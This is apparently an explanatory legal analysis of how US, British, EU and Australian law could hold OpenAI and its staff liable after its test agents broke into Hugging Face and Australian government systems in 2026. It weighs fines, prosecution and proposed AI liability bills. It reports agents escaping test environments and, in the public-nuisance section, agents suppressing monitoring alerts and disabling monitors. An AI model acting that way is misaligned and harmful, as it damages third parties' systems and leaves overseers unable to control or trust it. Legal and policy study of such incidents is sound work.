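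The penalties depend almost entirely on how the judge counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation by each of two defendants, the total is $400,000. That sum would be negligible for OpenAI, which was seeking funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The News International's *Sam Altman faces new legal risks as OpenAI uncovers hacks* (2026).

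Counting misleading statements could produce a much larger figure. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge found more than 275,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related advertising law, counting many individual copies of brochures and other materials as separate violations. At $1,250 each, the penalties came to $344 million, which an appeals court reduced to $302 million in 2022. OpenAI's safety claims reached many people online, but a judge would need some evidence of who saw them and might find a huge total disproportionate to the harm.

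Hugging Face would probably get little of this money. Penalties go to the government, and an order to return money covers what the defendant took from the victim, but OpenAI did not receive the money that Hugging Face spent investigating the break-in. The orders may matter more to Hugging Face than the payments, because they could bind OpenAI to safeguards that it currently adopts by choice.

An executive could have been a defendant under the Unfair Competition Law. In *People v. Toomey* (1984), a California appeals court upheld penalties against a company's president personally because he controlled its unlawful sales practices. Bonta may not yet have similar evidence about anyone at OpenAI, and his office has complained that the company is withholding information.

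Florida's June lawsuit over ChatGPT names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and includes claims of deceptive practices and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General separately opened a criminal investigation after prosecutors read ChatGPT's conversations with a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. Neither case is about hacking, but they show that at least one state is willing to pursue Altman by name and to use criminal powers against OpenAI.

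### Is a careless AI laboratory a public nuisance?

Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, an old civil wrong that covers acts such as blocking a road or polluting a river. In California it means a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a community or a considerable number of people. A public official can ask a court to order the person responsible to end the nuisance, a remedy called abatement.

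In recent decades, states and cities have used nuisance law to sue companies whose products caused widespread harm, especially makers of lead paint and sellers of opioid painkillers. Judges have disagreed sharply about whether the law covers such cases.

| Case | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lead paint, Rhode Island (2008) | The state's highest court overturned a jury verdict against three companies | They no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children, and the state had not shown interference with a public right |
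| Lead paint, California (2017) | An appeals court upheld the liability of three companies, which later settled for $305 million | They had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous |
| Opioids, Oklahoma (2021) | The state's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson | Nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product |
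| Opioids, Orange County and other Californian governments (2021) | A trial judge ruled for four drug makers | The governments had not proved that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions |
| Opioids, San Francisco (2022) | A federal judge held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable, and it later agreed to pay about $230 million | Its pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks |

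These results understate what the theory achieved, because opioid companies agreed to pay more than $50 billion in settlements nationwide, often before any trial.

The California lead paint case, *People v. ConAgra*, matters most for OpenAI because trial judges in the state must follow it. The appeals court required proof that the companies actually knew of the hazard. To win on nuisance, Bonta therefore has to prove knowledge of a danger, but not an intention to break into a computer. This is probably why the complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models that "it knew to be dangerous". The alarm of 27 June and the employees' email about monitoring would be useful evidence of that knowledge, although they would not prove a hacking charge.

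OpenAI is also a better target than the paint and drug makers in one respect, because it was running the agents on its own machines when they attacked. The manufacturers had sold their products years earlier, and other people decided where to apply the paint or whether to prescribe the pills. Walgreens is a closer comparison, because the judge held it responsible for how it ran its own pharmacies after warning signs appeared.

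The state will have more trouble showing interference with a public right. The Rhode Island court distinguished between a right that everyone shares, such as using a public highway, and a private right that many people happen to have. Hugging Face's right to keep strangers out of its servers looks private. Bonta's answer is that everyone is in danger, because without safeguards these models threaten "anything connected to the internet", as he said at a press conference, according to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

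That answer would be persuasive if an agent had disabled hospitals or payment systems, but the damage so far is much narrower. OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data, product functionality or service availability. It must have meant its own customers' data, because agents opened five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers. Even so, few members of the public can have noticed any effect. The state would have to rely on the risk of a worse attack, and no court appears to have decided whether using the internet safely is a public right.

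The state may also struggle to show that there is still a danger to abate. The paint companies' money was meant to make homes safe where dangerous paint was still on the walls, whereas OpenAI's agents left Hugging Face in July. As evidence that the danger continues, Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, limiting internet access and adding monitors. A judge may see little left to abate if these measures work, but the state's argument becomes much stronger if agents can switch off the monitors.

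### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a case similar to California's. It enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and does not have to prove intent to deceive. The FTC has treated poor computer security as an unfair practice, and a federal appeals court accepted this in 2015 in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, whose systems criminals had entered three times.

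To prove that OpenAI's testing was unfair, the FTC would have to show that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that its benefits did not outweigh. The injury to consumers from the July attack seems small, so a claim about misleading safety statements would be easier to prove. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can obtain a 20-year order and seek fines if the company breaks it.

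FTC orders can also bind executives. After a data breach at the alcohol delivery company Drizly exposed the information of about 2.5 million customers, the FTC imposed security obligations on its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, that would still apply if he moved to other companies. The FTC needed neither a criminal charge nor proof that he wanted the breach.

The FTC does not appear to have announced any action over the 2026 intrusions. If it opened an investigation, employees who hid an incident from it would risk the same obstruction charge that Uber's former security chief faced.

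### Private lawsuits and action abroad

LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology), the advocacy group that sued OpenAI in September, wants a court to stop the company's agents from hacking again. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the case without merit. Unlike Bonta, a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST may struggle to show this because no agent attacked it. Other claims also generally require the claimant to have suffered harm itself.

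Hugging Face would not have that difficulty, but it has reportedly asked OpenAI for $100 million without going to court. The Associated Press, CalMatters and Xinhua reports on California's case mention no lawsuit by Hugging Face, its customers or OpenAI's shareholders over the intrusions. A small case could have gone unnoticed, however, and companies often settle such disputes privately. A settlement would leave the main legal questions undecided, including whether the cost of investigating an AI intrusion counts as property damage.

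The same reports mention no charge or lawsuit by a foreign government, although California alleges that OpenAI's agents reached foreign government databases containing health information. An affected government could consider its own hacking and data protection laws, some of which differ from American law on what the person responsible must have intended.

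## Would the answer differ in Britain, the European Union or Australia?

The answer would probably be the same in Britain and the European Union, because their main hacking offences also require someone to have known or intended that an agent would enter a computer without permission. It might differ in Australia, where the federal Criminal Code can attribute an intention to a company because of its culture, perhaps even if no employee had that intention.

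OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that in June, during internal training and evaluation, the company's models also accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The websites included a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until mid-September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of that disclosure inadequate.

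### Britain

Section 1 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to anyone who "causes a computer to perform any function" in order to get into a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. This wording mostly avoids the American dispute about who "accessed" a computer. An engineer who launches an agent has caused her employer's computer to perform a function, whichever computers the agent then tries to reach. She can be guilty even if the agent never gains access, and she need not have a particular target in mind.

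But she must intend to gain access, and the access she intends must be unauthorised. If she sends the agent to a practice server that her employer owns, she intends only authorised access, even if the agent ends up in a stranger's network. Anthropic's staff would also have a defence, because they believed that the target was fictional. A developer whose agents strayed in nearly every test would find it harder to deny intent, because since a House of Lords decision in 1998, English juries may find that a defendant intended a result if she knew it was virtually certain.

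Section 3 covers recklessness about harm, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised. It applies to someone who does such an act in relation to a computer and either intends to impair a computer or data or is reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. An engineer who discovers that her agent is inside a theatre's booking system, and tells it to carry on although she realises that it may crash the system, is guilty even if the system survives. The comparable American offence requires actual damage. If she never learned where the agent was, she is not guilty under section 3, however careless the test was.

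The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has a more serious offence, section 3ZA, for unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage, for example to human welfare or the economy. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment in the worst cases. This offence also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised.

Britain has traditionally been much more reluctant than the United States to attribute an employee's guilt to a company. The leading case is *Tesco v Nattrass*, decided in 1971 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. A Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, but a customer had to pay full price because the cheaper packs had run out. The shop manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault was another person's. The Lords accepted that the manager of one shop among hundreds was "another person",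 because he was not part of the company's directing mind.

This rule protected large companies best, because their senior people were furthest from the daily work. In 2018 British courts dismissed fraud charges against Barclays, partly because even its chief executive lacked final authority over the deals.

Parliament has since relaxed the rule. Since 26 December 2023, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has made companies liable for economic crimes committed by a senior manager, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. That change did not cover hacking, but the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended it to all offences. Section 250 of that Act has been in force since 29 June 2026, according to rradar, another law firm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two weeks later. British prosecutors would generally still need a link to Britain, such as a suspect or an affected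 computer there.

A senior manager does not need a particular title. The law firm Withers says the term is likely to cover people who play a significant role in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities are managed, or who actually manage them. The head of all testing at an AI company might qualify, but the engineer on call on 27 June almost certainly would not. The senior manager must also commit the offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of her authority, as the law firm Reed Smith points out. The new rule therefore helps prosecutors who have evidence against a senior manager, but not if the manager was merely careless.

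The rule makes a company guilty of a manager's offence, but it doesn't make a manager guilty of the company's. Under some British statutes, including the main workplace safety law, a director is guilty if the company's offence resulted from her neglect. The Computer Misuse Act has no such clause, so a manager is guilty only if she commits the offence herself or knowingly helps someone else commit it. Since September 2025 it has also been an offence for a large organisation to fail to prevent a fraud meant to benefit it, but Parliament has not created an equivalent offence for hacking.

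### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) sets minimum standards that every member state except Denmark must include in its own law. A prosecutor would therefore charge someone under national law, such as that of France or Germany, and the details vary by country.

The directive requires states to punish intentional access to an information system without right, at least where the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Hugging Face's internal servers would qualify, but a German wiki that lets any visitor write might not. States must also punish people who disrupt systems or damage data, but only if they do so intentionally. The directive's preamble excludes people who lack criminal intent, such as someone who does not know that their access is unauthorised. Anthropic's staff would fall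 within this exclusion if the company's account of them is accurate.

Article 10 makes a company liable for an offence committed for its benefit in two situations. In the first, the offender has a leading position in the company, such as one with authority to take decisions or exercise control. In the second, a more junior person commits the offence, and a leader's "lack of supervision or control" made it possible. Suppose a salesman at an AI laboratory uses its agent to copy a competitor's price list, and the head of sales never checks how he uses the agent. The laboratory can be liable even though she knew nothing about the theft. A British court would probably acquit the laboratory on the same facts, because the salesman is not a senior manager.

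The supervision rule applies only if poor supervision allowed a person under the company's authority to commit one of the directive's offences, and the access offence requires intent. OpenAI's supervision looks poor, because its monitors were off and its staff let a test continue after an alarm. But if the engineer and her supervisor were only careless, neither committed the access offence. The agent cannot have committed it either unless a court treats software as a person.

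The Budapest Convention is a 2001 treaty on computer crime that the United States, Britain and Australia have all joined. Its Article 12 contains almost the same rule on companies, but more clearly requires the offender to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. The treaty sets out what laws governments must pass, so a prosecutor could not charge OpenAI under it.

Under Article 11 of the European Union directive, a company that is liable for an offence by one of its leaders must face fines, which may be "criminal or non-criminal". The non-criminal option matters in Germany, where courts can fine a company but cannot convict it of a crime. National law may also let a court ban the company from doing business or close it down. Managers can still be prosecuted as perpetrators, inciters or accessories, but the directive does not make a manager guilty merely for supervising someone badly.

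### Australia's corporate culture rule

Part 10.7 of Australia's Criminal Code contains the federal offences for computer intrusions and the unauthorised modification of data, according to AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime*. Section 478.1 carries up to two years in prison for someone who intentionally causes access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Restricted data is data protected by an access control, such as a login. Section 477.2 carries up to ten years for causing an unauthorised modification of data. The person must know that the modification is unauthorised, but again need only be reckless about whether it will impair data.

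Two definitions in Australia's Criminal Code help prosecutors. A person "causes" access if her conduct substantially contributes to it, which could easily include launching the agent. A person intends a result if she is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. An American prosecutor would have to argue that practical certainty counts as intent under the CFAA, but the Australian Code largely settles the point.

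The larger difference is in how the Code treats companies. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide *Division 12* notes that a company can nearly always act only through a human agent. In a hacking test, that agent could be the engineer who started the run. Under section 12.3, prosecutors can then prove the company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that it expressly or tacitly authorised or permitted the offence.

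Prosecutors can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, which resembles the British approach. They can also show that the company's culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required staff to obey it. The Attorney-General's Department says these rules "go well beyond the familiar". "Corporate culture" includes any "attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct, or practice" in the company or the relevant part of it, according to the Code extracts in the US International Trade Administration's *Business Ethics*.

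Suppose a courier company pays bonuses to drivers who finish routes that can't be completed without speeding, and throws away their speeding tickets unread. No manager tells anyone to speed, but a jury could conclude that the company tolerates it. Similarly, if an AI laboratory's staff saw agents enter other people's systems month after month and accepted this as a normal part of testing, a prosecutor could argue that the laboratory's culture permitted the next intrusion, and that this establishes the laboratory's intent even though no employee intended the intrusion.

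The defence would have a good argument that section 12.3 does not apply. The section covers a company that permitted "the commission of the offence", and if nobody intended the access, arguably there was no offence to permit. A prosecutor could reply that the section exists to attribute a state of mind to the company, so requiring a guilty employee would defeat much of its purpose. The prosecutor's reading seems slightly better, but no court appears to have applied the section to an AI agent.

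The culture must also relate to the particular law, and a laboratory can be careless about monitoring without tolerating break-ins. OpenAI's executives reportedly put the release schedule first when two employees warned them about monitoring, which helps a prosecutor, but OpenAI could point to its attempts to contain the agents and its instructions to use only the specified flaw. The alarm of 27 June might not count as an earlier warning, because the Australian intrusions also happened in June.

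Prosecutors have seldom used the culture rule. The Australian Law Reform Commission (2020) reviewed the Code's treatment of companies after the attorney-general cited the regime's complexity and its "challenges as a mechanism for attributing corporate criminal liability". The Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence* explains that a separate rule lets courts add together the conduct of several employees. That rule applies only to crimes of negligence, and the hacking offences described here require more than negligence.

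The culture rule does not apply to individuals, so an Australian prosecutor would have to prove an executive's own state of mind to convict her.

### The same escape in four places

Suppose a laboratory tests a hacking agent, which gets past a login and copies staff records from a ski resort in the same country. Agents have escaped before, and managers did little about it. The table shows whether the laboratory itself would be liable for unauthorised access, depending on who intended the break-in. In the second and third versions, the person who intended it was acting for the laboratory's benefit.

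| Place | Nobody intended it | A junior engineer intended it, and no manager knew | The head of testing ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not guilty | Guilty, because one employee is enough | Guilty |
| Britain | Not guilty | Not guilty, because the engineer is not a senior manager | Guilty if she is a senior manager acting within her authority |
| European Union | Not liable | Liable if a leader's poor supervision made it possible | Liable if she has a leading position |
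| Australia | Possibly guilty, if prosecutors prove a culture that tolerated intrusions or failed to require compliance | Guilty if prosecutors prove the same about its culture | Guilty if she is senior enough, unless the company proves it took proper care to prevent the offence |

A prosecutor with strong evidence against one junior employee would have the best chance of convicting the company in the United States, because she would not need to prove anything about its managers or culture. The public evidence about the 2026 intrusions identifies no such employee. On that evidence, the best chance is in Australia, although the argument is untested.

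A case over the Medicare portal would face other obstacles. Prosecutors would have to show that the agents reached restricted data, not just public statistics. If all of OpenAI's conduct took place abroad, they would also need the attorney-general's written consent to charge a foreign company. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "minor" in terms of personal privacy, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over it, according to a *Guardian* report that Bot Mutiny cites. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported that some experts wanted charges.

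In November the Australian government accepted a recommendation to explore criminal liability for a company that develops a harmful AI model and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The offence would not depend on the culture rule. According to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, no other country has such a law. Under the proposal the harmful conduct could be the model's own, whereas Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud requires a person to commit the fraud.

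## Should the firm, its executives or both pay, and should the law change?

Australia's proposed offence would punish companies, while some of OpenAI's American critics also want executives to go to prison. On current evidence, the best policy is probably to make the company pay for the damage through civil law, charge individuals only if they knew about an intrusion or lied about one, and write any new criminal law to cover future tests.

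### Why charge people?

When a court fines a company, the shareholders bear the cost, and most of them had no say in how the company tested its models. One of OpenAI's shareholders is a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, which owned about 26 per cent of the business after a restructuring in October 2025. Defenders of corporate fines answer that shareholders also profit when a company saves money on safety, and that they can replace directors who take bad risks. The argument about replacing directors is weaker at OpenAI, where the foundation appoints them.

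A rich company can also treat fines as a cost of doing business. Suppose isolating a hacking test properly would delay a product and cost the developer $50 million. If it skips the isolation, there is a 20 per cent chance that an agent will escape and a court will fine the company $10 million. The expected fine is $2 million, so skipping the isolation is cheaper. At the same odds, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to change the decision.

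American courts could impose a fine of that size only if the crime caused a very large gain or loss. The usual maximum is $500,000 for each felony, but a court can raise it to twice the gain or loss from the crime. If prosecutors won a conviction and proved that Hugging Face had lost the $100 million it reportedly demanded, the maximum would be $200 million. That is about 0.014 per cent of the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking. Congress could raise the limit, though, so the small size of the fine is a better argument for larger fines than for prison.

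An executive might take a small risk of prison more seriously than a large risk to the company's money, because she would have to serve the sentence herself. By contrast, Delaware law lets a company reimburse an officer's legal costs, and even a criminal fine, if she acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think her conduct was unlawful. Companies also buy insurance for many such costs.

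But the threat of prosecution affects only people who think they might be charged. Most individuals charged alongside companies have been middle managers or lower-level staff, so a chief executive may worry less than an on-call engineer. The threat could also drive careful people away from safety jobs, because the people in those jobs receive the warnings. Charging only people who knew about an intrusion or hid one would reduce that risk, because nobody would be charged for an honest mistake about an alarm.

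### Why charge the company?

OpenAI's mistakes look organisational. Different people left the monitors off, let a test continue after an alarm, and restarted it a few days after another team found the package server compromised. If prosecutors charged only the engineer who misjudged the alarm, she would take the blame for a system she did not design, and the system could stay unchanged.

A federal judge can put a convicted company on probation for up to five years and require it to adopt a compliance programme. For an AI developer, the conditions could include isolated test networks, working monitors and visits from an outside inspector. Deferred prosecution agreements can contain similar terms. But a company may not keep its promises, as the Justice Department concluded about Boeing, and few judges or prosecutors could tell for themselves whether a test network was secure.

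Prosecutors also worry about destroying a company and its employees' jobs. The standard example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. It had about 28,000 American employees when prosecutors charged it in 2002, and it collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. But Andersen seems to have been unusual. *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2013) looked at publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction.

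Prosecutors can pursue both the company and its staff, as they did in the Ticketmaster case. Pursuing both answered some of the complaints that punishing a company hurts innocent shareholders and that punishing employees makes them scapegoats.

### What studies of deterrence have found

There are too few cases to measure whether punishment makes AI developers more careful, so the best available evidence comes from other industries.

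*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. After a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. Most of the improvement came from other mills, whose managers had learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines. This is good evidence that fining companies can reduce violations. But the mills had numerical pollution limits and regularly reported their discharges, whereas AI developers have no comparable limit for how secure a test must be.

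Private lawsuits can deter companies too. In *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (1981), Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Joseph Sidak found that American bakers cut markups on bread when the government more actively enforced the law against price fixing. The criminal penalties were small, and the economists concluded that bakers mainly feared the private damages claims that followed government cases. This finding supports making it easier for companies like Hugging Face to sue.

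The evidence for prison is weaker. David Weisburd, Elin Waring and Ellen Chayet (1995) followed people convicted of white-collar crimes for about ten years and found that those sent to prison were no less likely to reoffend than similar people who were not. But the study could not show whether seeing a colleague go to prison deters other executives, which is the effect supporters of prosecution care about most.

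A later review, *What Works?* by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016), found mixed evidence that single measures reduce corporate crime, and more consistent effects when authorities combined several. Research on ordinary crime suggests that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. A developer that expected an inspection every few months and a moderate penalty for each unsafe test would probably take more care than one facing a tiny chance of a highly publicized trial.

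Congress could also require precautions directly. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm. The ability to shut down a model would not by itself have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening.

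### Why charge nobody under the present law?

One objection to prosecution is that people should be able to know in advance what the criminal law forbids. In 1960, two Black students sat down in a drugstore restaurant in Columbia, South Carolina, and refused to leave. The state's trespass law covered entering after a warning to keep out, and the students had received no such warning. The state's highest court upheld their convictions by reading the law to also cover staying after being asked to leave. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions in *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) because the students could not have foreseen that reading.

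A developer could make a similar argument if a court stretched "intentionally accesses" to cover a reckless test. Prosecutors would answer with *United States v. Lanier* (1997), in which the Supreme Court held that fair warning does not require an earlier case with nearly identical facts. That answer would work against an engineer who knew her agent was inside a hospital's network and told it to continue, since she could hardly be surprised that this was illegal. It would not work as well against an engineer who merely underestimated the seriousness of an alarm.

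The weak case on intent is also a practical objection to charging OpenAI. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should bring a charge only if the admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict. If they charged OpenAI without evidence of intent and lost, the ruling could make later cases harder, including stronger ones. They can still investigate, and a grand jury can demand internal messages, which might supply the evidence that the public record lacks.

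Critics also fear that prosecutors would choose defendants for political reasons or for publicity. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* argues that, if the law allowed it, enforcers and private claimants would be tempted to pursue an AI provider instead of the user who broke the law, because the provider is more prominent and seems able to pay. The article is about securities law, and OpenAI was using its own agents in July, so it was not being blamed for a customer's actions. But several developers have disclosed intrusions, and a prosecutor would need a good reason to charge only the most famous one.

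Politics could influence whom prosecutors charge. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that top AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. If the Justice Department later charged only a company that had refused to sign, the company would suspect retaliation. It would struggle to get the case dismissed, because courts require clear evidence that prosecutors spared similar offenders and acted from an improper motive. Politics could also protect a guilty company if officials thought a trial would help China. Published criteria that apply to every developer would help with both problems, though they could not remove prosecutors' discretion.

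The most serious objection is that the threat of prosecution could discourage disclosure. If a developer expects a search of its own records, like the one Anthropic conducted, to produce evidence for a prosecution, its lawyers may advise against searching.

Experience in aviation suggests that fear of punishment can suppress reports. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that protected air traffic controllers and others who reported their own mistakes, with exceptions for the worst conduct. Controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and in the first year after the change they filed more than 900. They were individuals reporting mostly small errors, so the figures are not a guide to how a large company would behave, but they do support protecting an engineer who promptly reports a stray AI agent.

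Congress could protect honest reports without protecting people who conceal incidents, and it could make reporting compulsory. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that developers should have to disclose their incident logs to third parties. A company could not refuse on the ground that the logs might incriminate it, because only individuals have the constitutional right against self-incrimination. Companies could not report intrusions they had never looked for, so the rules would also have to require monitoring.

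### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the CFAA. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced, but LaCasse reports only that the senators planned to introduce it.

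The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026) draws on foreign press coverage in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* to set out separate tests for the operators and developers of AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic could be both, because they were running agents built on their own models.

Under the bill, operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. It is unclear whether an operator must know that damage will follow. If so, the bill adds little to present law, which may already treat practical certainty as intent. But if it is enough to run an agent despite a known and serious risk, the bill would fill the largest gap in the CFAA. An engineer could then be guilty if she saw traffic leaving her test network, realised that the agent might be attacking someone and let it run. Hawley seems to have had this second meaning in mind,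 since Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he had earlier described a bill that would make users liable for "reckless deployment".

Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. As 葉 reports it, the test concerns what a developer knew about the agent's abilities, so the developer need not have known about a particular break-in. OpenAI would meet the knowledge requirement because it was measuring how well its models could hack.

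A "should have known" standard would matter more for a company that never checked. Suppose a start-up sells an agent that orders stock for florists. The agent is built on a general model whose published test results show strong hacking skills, but nobody at the start-up reads them. If the agent breaks into a wholesaler's system to find lower prices, the start-up could not defend itself under that standard by saying it didn't know the agent could hack.

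For a large laboratory, the dispute would therefore be about what safeguards were reasonable. A negligence suit would involve a similar question, but here the developer could also be convicted of a crime. The "should have known" standard is also lower than the one Hawley first described. Roll Call reported that he wanted AI firms to be liable for "reckless design". Requiring recklessness for the crime and keeping "should have known" for civil claims would be fairer, especially while experts disagree about which safeguards a test needs.

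According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), federal cybersecurity and national security agencies have issued guidance indicating that they will expect companies to govern, monitor and explain what their AI agents do. Congress could turn this kind of guidance into specific rules, such as a ban on running a hacking test without working monitors, which would make fair notice much less of a problem.

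| Part of the bill, as 葉 reports it | Gap in existing law | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' liability | The CFAA's access offences require an intent to enter the computer | The operator may have to know that harm will follow, or only that it might |
| Developers' liability | A developer may not have "accessed" a computer that a customer's agent entered | Nobody has settled what safeguards are reasonable |
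| Civil liability for both | Negligence law often excludes financial loss, such as the cost of an investigation | The CFAA already bars civil suits over negligently designed software |
| Enforcement by the US attorney general and state attorneys general | States have to rely on their own laws | State officials do not normally prosecute federal crimes |

Congress would have to deal with the CFAA's existing bar on suits over negligent design. Otherwise one part of the statute would let a victim sue a developer for missing safeguards, while another would bar much the same claim.

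Congress often lets state attorneys general bring civil suits under federal statutes, and a similar power here could have let California sue OpenAI directly over the break-in. Letting them bring federal criminal charges would be a much bigger change, and a defendant would probably argue that the Constitution reserves that power for federal officials.

Murphy said that executives could go to jail if their companies' products cause damage, but 葉 lists no separate rule for executives. Whether Murphy is right may depend on whether "developer" and "operator" include individuals who control the work or only companies. If only companies are included, prosecutors would still have to show that an executive helped with or took part in the offence. Congress could remove the doubt by expressly covering responsible corporate officers, as it did in the Clean Water Act, though it should then let executives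 argue that they lacked the power to prevent the intrusion.

No version of the bill could lead to a conviction for the July attack, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The bill also may not pass. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. At the hearing on 30 September, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete with China.

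### Should a hacking law mention AI?

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, doubts that a special rule for AI would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be "technology neutral". The history of the CFAA gives his objection some support. A law written in 1988 in response to the Morris worm might have covered only programs that copy themselves, which would have excluded OpenAI's agents. A definition of "AI agent" written in 2026 could become outdated in the same way.

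The drawback of a fully neutral rule, though, is its breadth. If Congress made it a crime to run any program recklessly and thereby enter someone else's computer, the law would cover even a student whose home-made network scanner strays into a neighbour's printer.

A definition based on what the software does might avoid both problems. The offence could cover anyone who recklessly runs a program that can choose its own targets and break into them. That would include the Morris worm and OpenAI's agents, whatever technology they used, but not a person who mistypes an address. Security companies also use such programs, so Congress would still need to protect companies that get permission and take reasonable care.

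### Should it be easier or harder to sue?

LaCasse reports that Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested to senators that Congress let consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA for losses from an agent's cyberattack. He also recommended strict civil liability for deaths and serious physical injuries linked to such attacks. The first proposal would help with financial losses, which most of the 2026 intrusions caused. The second would matter if, for example, an agent shut down a hospital's equipment and patients were seriously hurt.

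*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports on Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a bill meant to help third parties bring claims against AI developers. Hugging Face would count as a third party in the ordinary sense, since it was not using the agents that attacked it. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's bill that has the same aim and is in draft form.

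Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let the attorney general, state attorneys general and private claimants sue over defective designs and missing warnings, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Businesses that deploy a system could also be liable in some circumstances. The text of the *AI LEAD Act* has a separate title on "unconscionable" limits on liability, so the bill addresses contracts as well as defective systems.

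The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, goes further in a model bill that would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models. The bill would void contracts that require others to cover a developer's losses, because a developer could otherwise pass the cost of its liability to customers. Victims would have six years from discovering an injury to sue. The institute has also drafted a product liability bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), because courts are unsure whether AI models count as products.

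Opponents think such rules would cost too much. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's 2025 bills would set back American AI and the economy. The Regulatory Review quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that making AI providers fully liable for all their varied output "would probably bankrupt them". His warning is reasonable for a chatbot that answers millions of questions about medicine and money, but much less convincing for hacking tests, because a developer chooses when to run them and can pause until they are secure.

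Axios raises the harder problem of how to divide the cost. A business might build an agent on an openly available model, run it on a cloud company's machines and give it a task that ends with an attack on another company. If the model's developer had to pay for everything, the business would have little reason to supervise the agent. Separate tests for developers and operators, as in the Hawley–Murphy bill, are a sensible start because each party would answer for the precautions it controlled.

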